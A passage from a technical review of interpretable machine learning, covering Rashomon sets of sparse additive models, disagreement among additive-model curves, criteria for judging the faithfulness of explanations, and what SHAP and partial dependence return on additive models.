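One can also study all the good models of a single type, rather than compare a handful of methods. In 2001 the statistician Leo Breiman used the name "Rashomon effect" for cases where many models predict almost equally well but explain the data differently. The Rashomon set contains every model in a class whose loss is within a chosen margin of the lowest loss in that class. *Exploring and Interacting with the Set of Good Sparse Generalized Additive Models* (Zhong, Chen and colleagues, 2023) presents a way to approximate this set for additive models whose curves are made of a limited number of steps.

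Let ω be the list of all the step heights in a model and L(ω) its loss, which combines the prediction error with penalties for large effects and for the number of steps. Once the positions of the steps are fixed, L has a single lowest point ω*, and near it

L(ω) ≈ L(ω*) + ½(ω − ω*)ᵀH(ω − ω*)

where H is the matrix of second derivatives. The models with a loss below a given limit therefore fill something close to an ellipsoid. Zhong and colleagues start from this ellipsoid and adjust it by gradient descent, making it as large as possible while penalising sampled models whose actual loss exceeds the limit. This took 13 seconds for a dataset of 768 diabetes patients and about six and a half minutes for MIMIC-II. To get a model with fewer steps, one requires neighbouring steps to have the same height. This cuts a slice through the ellipsoid, which a computer can calculate in under a thousandth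 of a second.

The ellipsoid is long in the directions where errors in different curves cancel. In the earlier example, two straight-line effects have true slopes of 1, a correlation of 0.95 and noise variance 1. With a 1% margin on squared error, the slopes can each move by 0.32 in opposite directions but only by 0.05 in the same direction, so the set includes a model with slopes of 1.32 and 0.68.

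A user can use the set to find how important a feature can be, measured by the average size of its contribution. For the diabetes data, glucose mattered more than any other feature even in the model that relied on it least. The user can also check whether some good model has a curve that always rises or always falls. The best diabetes model had an odd jump near 60 in its blood pressure curve, and the program found an alternative that falls steadily in 0.04 seconds. Finally, the user can draw a curve and ask for the closest good model. Two drawings that removed the same jump in other ways were not in the set, and the closest models kept a small jump.

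With a 1% margin, the sampled models predicted new cases nearly as well as the best model. On COMPAS, their average AUROC was 0.742, compared with 0.748 for the best model. On the other three datasets, their average was within 0.002 of the best model's.

Zhong and colleagues also used the set to check whether the P/F dip was robust. Of 10,000 sampled models for MIMIC-II, 7,012 had a downward jump near 330, and some of the others jumped upwards. Zhong and colleagues explain that the step contains only 0.012% of the cases, or about three patients, so its height hardly affects the loss. This is hard to reconcile with the 60% of patients whom Chen and colleagues place at the average, because the height of a step with that many patients could not vary so much between models. Presumably the unstable step is a narrow one next to the imputed value, although an appendix to the paper by Zhong and colleagues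 attributes the jump to imputation.

The 70% depends on the margin and on how the models are sampled, so it is not the probability that the dip is real. A fixed margin also doesn't account for the size of the dataset. A standard likelihood-ratio test compares 2n times the rise in average loss, where n is the number of samples, with a threshold that depends on the number of coefficients. For MIMIC-II, a 1% rise gives roughly 150, well above the threshold of 56 for 40 coefficients, so the set includes models that the test would reject. For the diabetes data, it gives about 8, below the threshold of 18 for 10 coefficients, so the set leaves out models that the test would not reject.

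*Amazing Things Come From Having Many Good Models* (2024) describes research finding that noisy outcomes make sets of good models larger. Reoffending and death in intensive care are both noisy outcomes. Zhang and colleagues think that giving experts a collection of good models is currently the best compromise. However, Zhong and colleagues' set contains only step-shaped curves, so it captures none of the disagreement between steps and splines.

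### Later comparisons

More recent studies support the finding that accurate additive models can draw different curves, though few examine the curves closely. *GAM(e) changer or not?* (Zschech, Weinzierl and colleagues, 2022) compared five kinds of additive model on 12 datasets and plotted the effect of age on income in the census data. The curve was smooth for splines and for GAMI-Net, a neural model with selected pair terms. The EBM's curve had the same general shape but many small steps. The NAM's curves were extremely jagged because the model overfitted at its default settings. *Challenging the performance-interpretability trade-off* (Kruschel, Hambauer and colleagues, 2025), a larger study by much the same group, compared seven additive models on 20 datasets.

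On data for predicting who will develop heart failure, *DNAMite* (2024) judged the body-mass curves of two earlier neural models too smooth, and those of its own model too jagged when smoothing was off. *dnamite* (2025), which describes the software version, explains that a single setting controls the smoothness. Without the true curve, "too smooth" is partly a matter of taste. The three models' curves also do not all show the same quantity. One shows the effect on the risk of heart failure within five years, and another shows the effect on a hazard rate that is constant over time.

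*BAM* (2026) presents a model that adds up 15 components, each a single smooth hill or valley over two features. On health data from 70,692 people, its AUROC was 0.824, compared with 0.825 for logistic regression, 0.829 for an EBM with single-feature curves and 0.831 for an EBM with pair terms. An analyst could thus explain the same diabetes predictions with straight lines, free-form curves or a set of hills. The models differed more in accuracy on bicycle rentals, where interactions are strong, with a typical error of 66 for the hills and 100 for the EBM without pair terms.

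The near-tie of 2021 does not hold everywhere. In *ParamBoost* (2026), three boosted additive models consistently predicted better than the others, including those based on splines and neural networks. Curves can also agree, as most did across the five fitting methods in *The Quadrilateral Loss*. *Beyond the Single-Best Model* (2025) averaged partial dependence curves over the near-best models from an automated search. These models need not be additive. For the effect of a building's surface area on its energy use, 90% of the best model's curve lay inside the band formed by these models, but in other cases the models diverged widely. Large benchmarks rarely test for differences between curves. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (2026), for instance, evaluates 16 interpretable models on predictive performance and training time.

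### When all the models agree

When models draw different curves for the same feature, some of the curves must be wrong, but curves that agree can also be wrong. Chen and colleagues found an example in records of pneumonia patients. The EBM's curve for heart rate was flat between 38 and 125, which includes the normal range, and added 0.22 to the log-odds of death there. But no patient in the data had a recorded heart rate in that range. The value was missing for 91% of patients, mostly because it was normal, and these missing values were entered as zero, where the curve showed the lowest risk.

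Chen and colleagues expect boosted trees, random forests and neural networks to make the same mistake, since most methods fill a gap by interpolating between the abnormal values on either side. A test set from the same records would have the same gap, so it would not reveal the mistake. The researchers lowered the curve across the gap by hand to about its level at zero. This required knowing how clinicians record a normal pulse, which they could not have learned by comparing models on these data.

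## Criteria for deciding whether an explanation reflects the model

The additive models in the last section produced different curves from the same data, but each model's curves described that model exactly. A large tree ensemble or an ordinary neural network has no such curves, so researchers have proposed indirect criteria for judging explanations of it. Additive models are a good test of these criteria because each feature's contribution is known, and a sound criterion should give those contributions the best score.

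### Faithfulness in degrees

Jacovi and Goldberg draw two rules from their distinction between faithfulness and plausibility. Evaluators should not ask people to judge how good an explanation is, because anyone who could judge that would already understand the model. They also should not score explanations against the correct answers, because explanations of wrong predictions should be as faithful as explanations of right ones.

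They also argue that faithfulness comes in degrees. An explanation approximates the model's reasoning and loses information, so it must be wrong for some inputs, and a determined researcher can refute almost any method with a counterexample. They think it is more useful to ask how faithful a method is for a particular model and task, or region of inputs. The full set of curves from an additive model loses no information, so this argument doesn't apply to it, but it does apply to a shortened list of the three most important features.

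They note that many existing tests assume that two models with the same predictions reason the same way. The earlier models for a duplicated feature, x₁ and 5x₁ − 4x₂, are a counterexample, because they make the same predictions but have different faithful curves. Other tests assume that each part of the input contributes independently, which holds exactly for an additive model before the link function but not for any model with interactions.

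### Agreement with the model's outputs

If an explanation can make predictions, an evaluator can measure how closely they match the model's. Selbæk and Hammer (2026), in *Evaluating Explanation Methods by the Predictors They Induce*, build such a surrogate by adding up one curve per feature:

g(x) = α₀ + c₁(x₁) + … + cₚ(xₚ)

Each curve averages zero, and α₀ only sets the overall level. The score is the share of the variance in the model's output F that g reproduces on held-out cases:

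R² = 1 − E[(F(x) − g(x))²] / Var(F(x))

Partial dependence gives a curve for each feature directly. SHAP and LIME explain one case at a time, so Selbæk and Hammer average each feature's contributions within 20 bins to get a curve.

If F is additive, its true components score 1, and so do its partial dependence curves, which differ from the components only by constants. If F has interactions but the features are independent, the partial dependence curves add up to the closest additive approximation of F. The amount by which their score falls below 1 then measures the interactions. Selbæk and Hammer point out that this gap is not an error in the explanation.

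On 13 real datasets and four kinds of model, partial dependence scored 0.70 on average and SHAP 0.80. Shuffling the values within each curve reduced these scores to −0.65 and −0.42, so the measure responds to the curves' shapes. As a control that used no explanation, Selbæk and Hammer averaged the model's outputs within bins of each feature and fitted a weight to each resulting curve. This scored 0.781, compared with 0.805 for partial dependence and 0.823 for SHAP with weights fitted in the same way. Both explanations scored higher than the control, but most of the score can be obtained without them.

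A surrogate can even match the model's outputs while ignoring the individual contributions. The SHAP values for a case always add up to the model's output minus its average. A surrogate that predicts a new case from the SHAP totals of nearby cases is therefore just averaging the model's nearby outputs, and Selbæk and Hammer point out that fabricated contributions with the same totals would work equally well. Likewise, if an additive model's contributions are 3 and 1, an explainer that reports 1 and 3 still gets the output exactly right. Carmichael and Scheirer (2023), in *How Well Do Feature-Additive Explainers Explain Feature-Additive Predictors?*, tested explainers on models with known contributions. The rank correlation between the explainers' accuracy in predicting the output and their faithfulness to those contributions ranged from 0.2 to 1.0, though each correlation is based on only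 four or five explainers.

When two dependent features nearly always agree, as wall insulation and the energy certificate did, testing an explanation on more cases of the same kind will rarely reveal that it credits the wrong one. To detect the error, the evaluator has to change one feature without changing the other.

### Deletion and insertion

A deletion test ranks the features by their reported contributions, replaces them one after another with baseline values, and records the output s. The faster the output falls, the better the explanation scores. An insertion test starts with every feature at its baseline and restores the top-ranked ones first, looking for a fast rise. One summary of the deletion curve, the area over the perturbation curve (AOPC), averages the drop over the first L steps:

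AOPC = (1/(L + 1)) × the sum over k = 0, …, L of [s(x) − s(x without its top k features)]

When an explanation only selects a set of features, comprehensiveness is the drop in output after removing that set, and sufficiency is the drop after removing everything else. A good explanation has a high comprehensiveness score and a low sufficiency score.

In an additive model, moving feature j from xⱼ to its baseline bⱼ lowers the sum by exactly

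fⱼ(xⱼ) − fⱼ(bⱼ)

whatever the evaluator has already removed. The order of removal doesn't affect any feature's drop, and the drops add up to the total. Removing features in order of these true contributions gives the fastest possible fall. Comprehensiveness and sufficiency also have to agree about sets of a given size, because whatever the selected features do not account for, the others do.

None of this holds when features interact. Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, give an example from consumer credit, where US law requires lenders to tell rejected applicants the principal reasons. In their example, a short credit history and high use of available credit together raise the log-odds of default by 4, but neither has any effect alone. A past delinquency adds 3 and recent credit inquiries add 2.5, for a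 total of 9.5. Correcting the credit history first lowers the log-odds by 4, and then correcting credit use changes nothing. In the reverse order, correcting credit use lowers them by 4. If each of the four factors is removed separately, the drops sum to 13.5.

The two set-based scores now favour different pairs of reasons:

| Reasons named | Comprehensiveness (high is good) | Sufficiency (low is good) |
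|---|---|---|
| Delinquency, inquiries | 5.5 | 4.0 |
| Credit history, delinquency | 7.0 | 6.5 |
| Credit history, credit use | 4.0 | 5.5 |

Researchers at Wells Fargo have proposed choosing reasons by Shapley values, which average a factor's effect over all orders of removal. Credit history and credit use would get 2 each, so the notice would name delinquency and inquiries. As Shanklin and colleagues point out, an applicant whose credit use was misreported would then have no reason to check it, even though correcting it would help more than correcting either factor in the notice. Removing one factor at a time doesn't always work either. If the penalty of 4 applied when either factor was adverse, correcting only one would change nothing for an applicant with both, and the test would assign no effect to either factor.

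### Log-odds and probabilities

A link function can have the same effect as an interaction. For example, an additive classifier might have a constant of 0 and two features that contribute 3 and 1 to the log-odds, relative to baselines where both components are zero.

| Features removed | Log-odds | Probability | Drop in log-odds | Drop in probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 0.982 | – | – |
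| The one contributing 3 | 1 | 0.731 | 3 | 0.251 |
| The one contributing 1 | 3 | 0.953 | 1 | 0.029 |
| Both | 0 | 0.500 | 4 | 0.482 |

On the probability scale, the first feature looks about 8.5 times as important as the second, not 3 times. The order of removal now matters. Removing the smaller contribution lowers the probability by 0.029 if it is removed first and by 0.231 if it is removed second. A deletion test still ranks the two features correctly, but a test that compares amounts would mark the correct values 3 and 1 as wrong.

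An evaluator can't always avoid this by working with log-odds. Some tree ensembles output probabilities of exactly 0 or 1, which have infinite log-odds, so the evaluator must cut them off at an arbitrary limit. On one dataset where 60% of predictions were at these extremes, Selbæk and Hammer got an R² of −2.11, caused entirely by the cut-off. EBMs and NAMs don't have this problem because they compute the log-odds before converting them to probabilities.

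### Predicting the size of a change

Deletion scores use only the ranking of the features. The infidelity score also tests the amounts. It subtracts a random perturbation I from the input and compares the actual change in output with the change that the explanation φ predicts:

infidelity = E[(φ·I − (s(x) − s(x − I)))²]

Here φⱼ is the predicted change in output per unit of feature j, and zero is a perfect score. Suppose both features in the classifier above are binary, with value 1 and baseline 0, and the perturbations switch off one or both. Then φ = (3, 1) has an infidelity of zero on the log-odds scale.

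Infidelity depends heavily on the perturbations. Small random noise tests the slope of each curve near the current value, which can be very different from the feature's contribution. An EBM's curves are flat within each bin, so noise that stays inside the bins never changes the output. An explanation of all zeros then scores perfectly, while contributions of 3 and 1, with noise of standard deviation 0.2, have an infidelity of 0.2² × (9 + 1) = 0.4.

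This mismatch may help explain why infidelity did worse than chance in a test by Selbæk and Hammer. They used several measures to compare pairs of explanations, one intact and one with the values in each curve shuffled. Infidelity, using noise of 0.2 standard deviations, ranked the intact explanation higher only 35% of the time. They suggest that infidelity depends mainly on the size of contributions, which shuffling preserves. That would explain a result near 50%, but not one as low as 35%.

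Faithfulness correlation did much better, ranking the intact explanation higher in 99.8% of pairs. This measure replaces random groups of features with baseline values and correlates the drop in output with the group's summed contributions. The true contributions of an additive model get a correlation of 1 if they use the same baseline. But contributions twice as large would also get a 1, so a high correlation doesn't show that the sizes of the contributions are correct.

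### Baselines and unfamiliar inputs

Removing a feature means replacing its value with a baseline, and the choice of baseline can reverse the ranking of features even in an additive model. The 74-year-old in the readmission model from the first section had one earlier stay. Compared with a patient under 50 with no earlier stays, age contributes 1.3 to the difference in log-odds and the stay contributes 0.7. Compared with a 60-year-old with no earlier stays, age contributes 0.5 and the stay still contributes 0.7. Both rankings are correct, so a test is fair only if it uses the same baseline as the explainer. For credit notices, Shanklin and colleagues favour a reference applicant close to the passing score, because the notice has to explain why this applicant fell short.

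*Back to the Baseline* (Picard, Boissin and colleagues, 2025) proves that the choice of baseline can determine which explainer gets the best deletion score, even for a linear model. Setting a feature to zero removes its weight times its value from the output, so methods that report this product score best. Adding random noise instead changes the output in proportion to the weight alone, so methods that report the weights score best. In tests of more than 15 explainers on an image classifier, the deletion rankings also changed greatly with the baseline.

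A test can also favour an explainer that works the same way as the test. *Value Zeroing*, a method for language models, zeroes features and measures the effect. *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information* (2026) notes that Value Zeroing should therefore be the theoretical upper bound on deletion tests that score changes in probability. *Learn to Rank* (2026) trains an explainer directly on deletion and insertion scores, so a good score on those tests shows that the training worked but is not an independent check.

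Removal also creates inputs unlike any in the training data, such as a photograph with grey patches. If the output changes, the cause may be that information was lost or that the image is strange. This affects insertion most, because it starts from an image made entirely of baseline values. Picard and colleagues found that insertion's rankings were stable across baselines, but that about 80% of the score came from images far from the training data. The baselines that removed the most information also produced the strangest images. Filling the gap with realistic content can fail too, because it may put the same information back. If a classifier recognises a husky by the snow behind it, an image generator will replace the snow with more snow. Picard and colleagues instead compute an image that the network's last layer treats as empty, which reduces the trade-off between removing information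 and staying close to the training data but doesn't eliminate it.

Unusual combinations of feature values do not cause problems for additive models, because each component depends only on its own feature. A single baseline value can still be misleading, as with the EBM's curve for the P/F ratio, which dips sharply at the average. An evaluator who removed this feature by setting it to its average would use the value at the bottom of the dip as the baseline and get the wrong contribution for most patients.

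Miró-Nicolau, Jaume-i-Capó and Moyà-Alcover (2024), in *A comprehensive study on fidelity metrics for XAI*, tried to measure how much unfamiliar inputs harm fidelity metrics. They trained decision trees on synthetic images of simple shapes and used four measures to score an explanation read from each tree. Black patches look normal on a black background but unfamiliar on a textured one.

| Measure | Black background | Textured background |
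|---|---|---|
| Faithfulness correlation | 0.787 | 0.298 |
| Faithfulness estimate (one region at a time) | 0.775 | 0.487 |
| Region perturbation (AOPC) | 0.219 | 0.233 |
| Infidelity | 5.99 | 86 million |

Miró-Nicolau and colleagues conclude that none of these measures is reliable enough for real use, because they expect a perfect explanation to score 1 on the first three and 0 on infidelity. This standard is too harsh for AOPC, which has no fixed maximum of 1. In the two-feature classifier above, the true contributions score (0 + 0.251 + 0.482)/3, or 0.244, on the probability scale, which is the highest possible score. They also constructed the "perfect" explanation themselves, weighting the pixels on a tree's decision path by how much they reduced impurity during training, which need not equal their effect on the output. Scores on the other three measures deteriorated sharply on textured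 images, which is better evidence of a problem, although the two backgrounds also involved different trees.

### Retraining and randomisation

A procedure called ROAR removes the supposedly important features from the training data, trains a new model and measures how much accuracy drops. Picard and colleagues report that ROAR retrains because, on inputs unlike the training data, the effect of lost information cannot be separated from the effect of the shift in the data. The new model is trained with those features missing, so inputs without them are no longer unfamiliar.

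But retraining changes the model under study. Suppose Model A predicts heating bills from the energy certificate alone. If we remove the certificate and retrain, the new model can use the wall insulation, and the typical error falls from 20.8 euros to 20.0. The certificate would then seem to make predictions worse, even though it is the only feature Model A uses. Retraining is useful for testing whether the remaining data can replace a feature, but it isn't evidence about what the original model did.

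Parameter randomisation changes the model while keeping the data fixed. As Picard and colleagues describe it, the evaluator progressively replaces the trained weights with random ones and checks whether the explanation changes. A related test trains the model on random labels. If an image explainer highlights the same edges throughout, its output depends on the image rather than the model.

The true components of a NAM pass the randomisation test, because randomising its networks would change its curves completely. An explainer that doubled every contribution or reversed every sign would also pass, because its output would change as well. Passing therefore doesn't establish that an explainer is faithful, though the test can expose one that is unfaithful.

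### Comparison with known contributions

A white-box test compares an explainer's contributions φⱼ with the true ones dⱼ, which the evaluator reads from the model. Carmichael and Scheirer use the Euclidean distance, √Σ(φⱼ − dⱼ)², and the cosine distance, 1 − φ·d/(|φ||d|). Cosine distance ignores scale, so an explainer that reported 6 and 2 for true contributions of 3 and 1 would have a cosine distance of 0 but a Euclidean distance of √10.

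An explainer's feature contributions can be compared fairly with the model's only if both define "contribution" the same way. SHAP measures contributions from the average prediction, while LIME returns the slopes of a local linear model, so Carmichael and Scheirer convert both before making the comparison. They found large errors in several popular explainers even on additive models. There is little reason to trust an explainer on other models if it fails on additive ones, but one that succeeds may still fail on a model with many more interactions.

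Some benchmarks take their known answers from the data. In *EXACT*, Clark, Wilming and colleagues (2024) create images in which they know which pixels carry information about the class, and they score explainers on whether they highlight those pixels. They acknowledge that a model may use only some of these pixels and that an explanation of such a model would be equally correct, so two of their scores reduce the penalty for omissions and a third avoids it. Other mismatches between the data and the model remain. For example, a benchmark that treated wall insulation as the correct answer, because it determines the heating bill, would penalize a true explanation of Model A. Known answers about the data therefore test faithfulness only when the model has learned what the designer expected.

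### Whether the measures agree

Recent studies find that only some measures agree with each other. When Selbæk and Hammer ranked four explainers on the same model and data, surrogate agreement had an average rank correlation of 0.45 with faithfulness correlation and 0.43 with infidelity. When they pooled all datasets and models, the correlations were 0.63 and 0.12. *DocXEval* (2026), which tested explainers on models that read documents, found strong correlations among five measures, including AOPC, faithfulness correlation and sufficiency. Infidelity and monotonicity did not correlate with any of the others.

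Those five measures mostly compare outputs before and after removing features, so they may share the same errors. Their agreement is therefore weak evidence that any of them is right. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) cites earlier evidence of weak correlations and recommends reporting several diverse measures along with their disagreements. This is sensible, but it doesn't settle which measure to act on when they conflict.

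Shanklin and colleagues argue that conflicts between criteria need not be measurement errors. They construct a function of four features and three explanations of one output, and infidelity, comprehensiveness and sufficiency each rank a different explanation first. In their view, each criterion formalizes a different claim one could make with an explanation, and which claim matters depends on the intended use. The additive case supports this view, because the true contributions do best on all three criteria when a model has no interactions and everyone uses the same baseline and the scale on which the model is additive. The shuffled curves are harder to excuse, since an explanation that assigns effects to the wrong feature values is wrong under any reasonable reading.

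### Which criterion answers which question

| Question | Criterion |
|---|---|
| Can the explanation predict the model's output on similar cases? | Surrogate agreement on held-out cases |
| Would the output change if certain features had other values? | Deletion or comprehensiveness, with those values as the baseline |
| Are certain features enough to produce the output? | Insertion or sufficiency |
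| Do the reported amounts match the model's response to a change? | Infidelity, with changes of the relevant size |
| Could a new model do without certain features? | Retraining after removal |
| Does the explanation depend on what the model learned? | Parameter randomisation |
| Does the explainer get the contributions right where they can be checked? | Comparison with known contributions |

A rejected applicant who wants to know what to correct needs the second test, run with values the applicant could realistically have. An auditor worried about forged energy certificates also needs the second test. Insertion and sufficiency check only one set of replacement values, and a guarantee for all possible values requires a formal proof, which can be very hard to compute. None of these criteria establishes that a feature is related to the outcome in the world. Haufe, Wilming and colleagues (2026)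 stress in *Explainable AI needs formalization* that an accurate model can rely on a suppressor variable, which has no statistical association with the outcome.

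## Tests of explanation methods on models with known contributions

Before running a white-box test on an additive model, one can work out what each explainer should return. This helps to distinguish real failures from differences in how the explainers define a contribution.

### What partial dependence and SHAP should return

Suppose a model's output before the link function is F(x) = β₀ + f₁(x₁) + … + fₚ(xₚ). When partial dependence fixes feature j at a value z and averages the outputs, only fⱼ changes with z, so the result is

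PDⱼ(z) = fⱼ(z) + a − mⱼ

where a is the average output and mⱼ is the average of fⱼ. The curve has the right shape but usually the wrong height. This holds even when features depend on one another, because the average of a sum needs only each feature's own distribution.

SHAP uses Shapley values, from game theory, to divide among the features the difference between the model's output for one case and its average output. If v(S) is the expected output when only the features in a group S are known, SHAP credits feature j with the average change in v when j joins the group, over all orders in which the features can join. The interventional version computes v by fixing the known features and drawing the others from the data without regard to the fixed values. In an additive model, adding feature j then always changes v by fⱼ(xⱼ) − mⱼ, where mⱼ is the mean of fⱼ over the data, so SHAP returns the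 centred component.

For the 74-year-old with one earlier hospital stay, SHAP would return 0.6 for age and 0.3 for the stay, as in the model's tables. Partial dependence would give −1.4 and −1.7, because each value includes the average log-odds of −2.0.

Bordt and von Luxburg, who proved the result for SHAP, also tested it on a fitted EBM. They used Kernel SHAP, which estimates interventional values, and its estimates for one feature lay almost exactly on that feature's step-shaped curve. SHAP returns the height of the curve at the case being explained, whereas LIME estimates a slope. Bordt and von Luxburg point out that, contrary to a common belief, SHAP does not approximate the model near that case.

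### How SHAP divides an interaction

Let f₁₂ be a pair term that satisfies the sum-to-zero condition, and draw the features independently. Knowing only x₁ or only x₂ then leaves the expected value of f₁₂ at zero. Whichever feature joins second gets the entire term, so each gets half of it on average. In a term with k features, only the last to join gets anything, and each feature is last in one order out of k. The SHAP value is therefore

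φⱼ = the sum of f_S(x_S)/|S| over all groups S that contain feature j

This sum can hide a strong effect. Take F = x₁ − x₁x₂, where the two features are independent and have mean zero. The formula gives φ₁ = x₁ − x₁x₂/2 and φ₂ = −x₁x₂/2. When x₂ = 2, the output is −x₁, so raising x₁ by one lowers the output by one. Yet φ₁ is zero for every value of x₁, because the single-feature effect and half of the interaction cancel, and φ₂ equals the entire output.

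Two cases with the same x₁ can also have different values of φ₁, so plots of SHAP values against a feature usually show scattered points instead of a curve. Bordt and von Luxburg note that nobody can tell from individual SHAP values whether a model consists of single-feature effects or complicated interactions.

n-Shapley values are intermediate between SHAP and a full decomposition, and assign separate contributions to all groups of up to n features. They are ordinary Shapley values when n = 1, and the components of the full decomposition for the chosen value function when n equals the number of features. If a model has no interactions among more than n features, the interventional n-Shapley values recover its components exactly.

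The full decomposition requires a lot of computation because p features form 2ᵖ groups, and it also needs many samples. On a checkerboard pattern in three features, Bordt and von Luxburg could estimate the interaction precisely. With seven features, they could detect the interaction but would have needed a prohibitive number of samples to estimate it precisely. Too few samples produced spurious effects for smaller groups of features, so an analyst could mistake estimation error for simple structure in the model.

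### Credit for a feature that the model ignores

The conditional version of SHAP instead draws the unknown features from their distribution given the known ones, so its value function v(S) is the expected output for cases that share the known values. Suppose the model is F = x₁ and the data contain a second feature, x₂, that the model does not use. Both features are normally distributed with mean 0 and variance 1, and their correlation is r.

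| Known features | Expected output |
|---|---|
| None | 0 |
| x₁ | x₁ |
| x₂ | r·x₂ |
| Both | x₁ |

If x₁ joins first, it adds x₁, and if it joins second, it adds x₁ − r·x₂. The unused feature adds r·x₂ if it joins first and nothing if it joins second. Averaging the two orders gives

φ₁ = x₁ − r·x₂/2 and φ₂ = r·x₂/2

whereas the interventional values are x₁ and 0. With r = 0.9, a case with x₁ = 0.5 and x₂ = 1.2 gets −0.04 for the feature that determines the output and 0.54 for the one that has no effect on it. Over the whole population, the typical (root mean square) contribution is 0.63 for x₁ and 0.45 for x₂.

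Shapley values satisfy a "dummy" axiom, which gives zero to any player that never changes the payoff. The conditional values do not violate this axiom. *A Comparative Study of Methods for Estimating Conditional Shapley Values* (Olsen, Glad and colleagues, 2023) states it in terms of the value function, which x₂ changes when x₁ is unknown. The axiom therefore guarantees zero credit for an unused feature only if that feature never changes the value function.

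Researchers disagree about which version to use. *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) gives the usual labels, calling interventional values "true to the model" because they credit only the features the model uses, and conditional values "true to the data" because they account for correlations between features. Supporters of conditional values object that interventional values require evaluating the model on combinations of features that may never occur. But conditional values are much harder to compute. Olsen and colleagues explain that this requires estimating the distribution of the missing features for every group of known ones, often with few similar cases to learn from.

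For a house with insulated walls and a matching energy certificate, the heating-bill model that uses only the certificate predicts a bill 20 euros below average. Conditional SHAP divides this reduction almost equally, with −10.4 for the certificate and −9.6 for the walls. This is wrong as a description of what the model computes, because the model ignores the walls. It does reflect a correlation in the data, since someone who knew only that the walls were insulated should expect a prediction 19.2 euros below average. But anyone interested in that effect can calculate the 19.2 directly. The Shapley average halves it, and would divide the credit further if there were more correlated features.

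Interventional values are therefore the better choice for judging faithfulness in an additive model, where unrealistic combinations of feature values do no harm. Such combinations matter more for a model with interactions, whose behaviour on impossible inputs can affect the SHAP values of ordinary cases. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* recommends that studies report the value function and reference they used, because the attributions have no definite meaning without them.

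### Explainers on 2,000 formulas and four datasets

Carmichael and Scheirer's white-box test covered five explainers: partial dependence, LIME, Kernel SHAP, MAPLE and SHAPR. MAPLE fits a local linear model, using a random forest to determine which cases are similar, and SHAPR estimates conditional Shapley values.

They first generated 2,000 random formulas with between 2 and 1,024 features, some of them unused, and interactions of up to three features. An explainer that gives one number per feature has no separate value for an interaction, so its output can't always be compared with the formula term by term. Their algorithm therefore links each term of the formula to every reported contribution that shares a feature with it. Linked items form a group, and the test compares the sum of the terms in each group with the sum of the contributions. If a formula contains x₁ and x₂x₃, the value for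 x₁ has to match the first term, and the sum of the values for x₂ and x₃ has to match the second.

Grouping features avoids penalising an explainer for how it divides an interaction, but a large group makes the test too easy. If all the features fall into one group, the test checks only the total, which SHAP gets right by construction. Carmichael and Scheirer therefore also report how closely the matched feature sets overlap, where 1 means a one-to-one match.

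All the explainers did worse as the number of features and interactions increased, and SHAP did best. However, each explainer's average covers only the formulas it could explain: 91% for SHAP, 82% for partial dependence, 80% for MAPLE, 40% for SHAPR and 39% for LIME. LIME seemed to improve with more features because its average left out the harder formulas, on which it had failed.

SHAPR did much worse than SHAP on interactions. Carmichael and Scheirer drew every feature independently, according to their earlier account of the test, *A Framework for Evaluating Post Hoc Feature-Additive Explainers* (2021). Conditional and interventional values are identical when features are independent, so SHAPR's extra error must come from estimation or from the different set of formulas it could handle.

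SHAP's values were far off for x₁ + exp(x₄) + log(x₁x₄) + x₄/x₁, where all the terms belong to one group. SHAP failed here because it measures contributions relative to the average output. If x₁ can be arbitrarily close to zero, the average of x₄/x₁ is infinite, so SHAP has no average output to use.

They then fitted additive models and neural networks with an additive structure, some including interaction terms, to real data. The table gives the average cosine distance between true and reported contributions. A distance of 0 means they point in the same direction, 1 means they are at right angles, and 2 means they point in opposite directions.

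| Data and model | SHAP | Partial dependence | LIME | MAPLE | SHAPR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boston house prices, additive model | 0.001 | 0.340 | 0.709 | 0.652 | 0.111 |
| Boston house prices, network | 0.001 | 0.278 | 0.182 | 0.431 | 0.209 |
| COMPAS, additive model | 0.000 | 0.821 | 0.781 | 0.863 | – |
| COMPAS, network | 0.001 | 0.328 | 0.062 | 0.274 | – |
| Home-equity credit, additive model | 0.003 | 0.795 | 0.949 | 0.962 | – |
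| Home-equity credit, network | 0.001 | 0.761 | 0.193 | 0.270 | – |
| Handwritten digits, network | 0.049 | 0.660 | 0.253 | 0.318 | 0.175 |

The derivation predicts SHAP's near-perfect scores, so they mainly confirm that Kernel SHAP's approximation works well on these models. They are weak evidence that SHAP would be faithful on a network with many interactions. SHAPR's score on the Boston data also depends partly on the quantity it estimates, because conditional values differ from the components when features are correlated, even if the estimates are perfect.

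LIME's errors have a mathematical cause too. Carmichael and Scheirer calculate each LIME contribution by multiplying LIME's slope by the feature's value, which can give the wrong contribution even when the slope is exact. For a component x² at x = 1, the exact slope is 2, so the reported contribution is 2 when the true one is 1.

Some of the failures would matter in an audit. One feature in the Boston data is calculated from the proportion of Black residents in each town, and the network's predictions depended on it. SHAP closely followed the network's curve for this feature. MAPLE missed the effect entirely, and LIME recovered only its average level, so an auditor who relied on either could have concluded that the network did not use race.

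Carmichael and Scheirer's lowest rank correlation between accuracy and faithfulness, the 0.2 mentioned earlier, came from the additive credit model.

### Why partial dependence scored badly

According to the derivation, partial dependence should have been perfect on the Boston additive model, apart from constants. It scored 0.340.

The matching is unlikely to be the reason. Partial dependence, LIME and SHAP all had the same overlap score of 0.979 on the Boston data, which means that nearly every contribution had a one-to-one match. The link function cannot be responsible either, because the Boston model predicts prices without one. (On COMPAS and the credit data, averaging probabilities instead of log-odds could have added a mismatch.)

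Constant offsets are a more likely cause. Carmichael and Scheirer add the average of the true component back to each SHAP value before comparing it with the true contribution. The equivalent step for partial dependence would be to subtract the average output a and add mⱼ, but they describe no such correction. In the readmission example, the true contributions are 0.6 and 0.3, and partial dependence gives −1.4 and −1.7. The cosine distance is 1.91, close to the maximum of 2, although both curves have the right shape. After centring, the distance is 0.

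They standardised the data before training, and if that included the outcome, a would have been close to zero. Partial dependence would still have been off by mⱼ for any component that did not average zero. They also report that some explained curves followed the true curve at the wrong height, and partial dependence gave several contributions the wrong sign in its worst explanation. A missing constant would cause both problems. Repeating the comparison with all the curves centred would show whether that was the cause. Until someone does so, the 0.340 is poor evidence that partial dependence misrepresents additive models.

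### Additive summaries of other models

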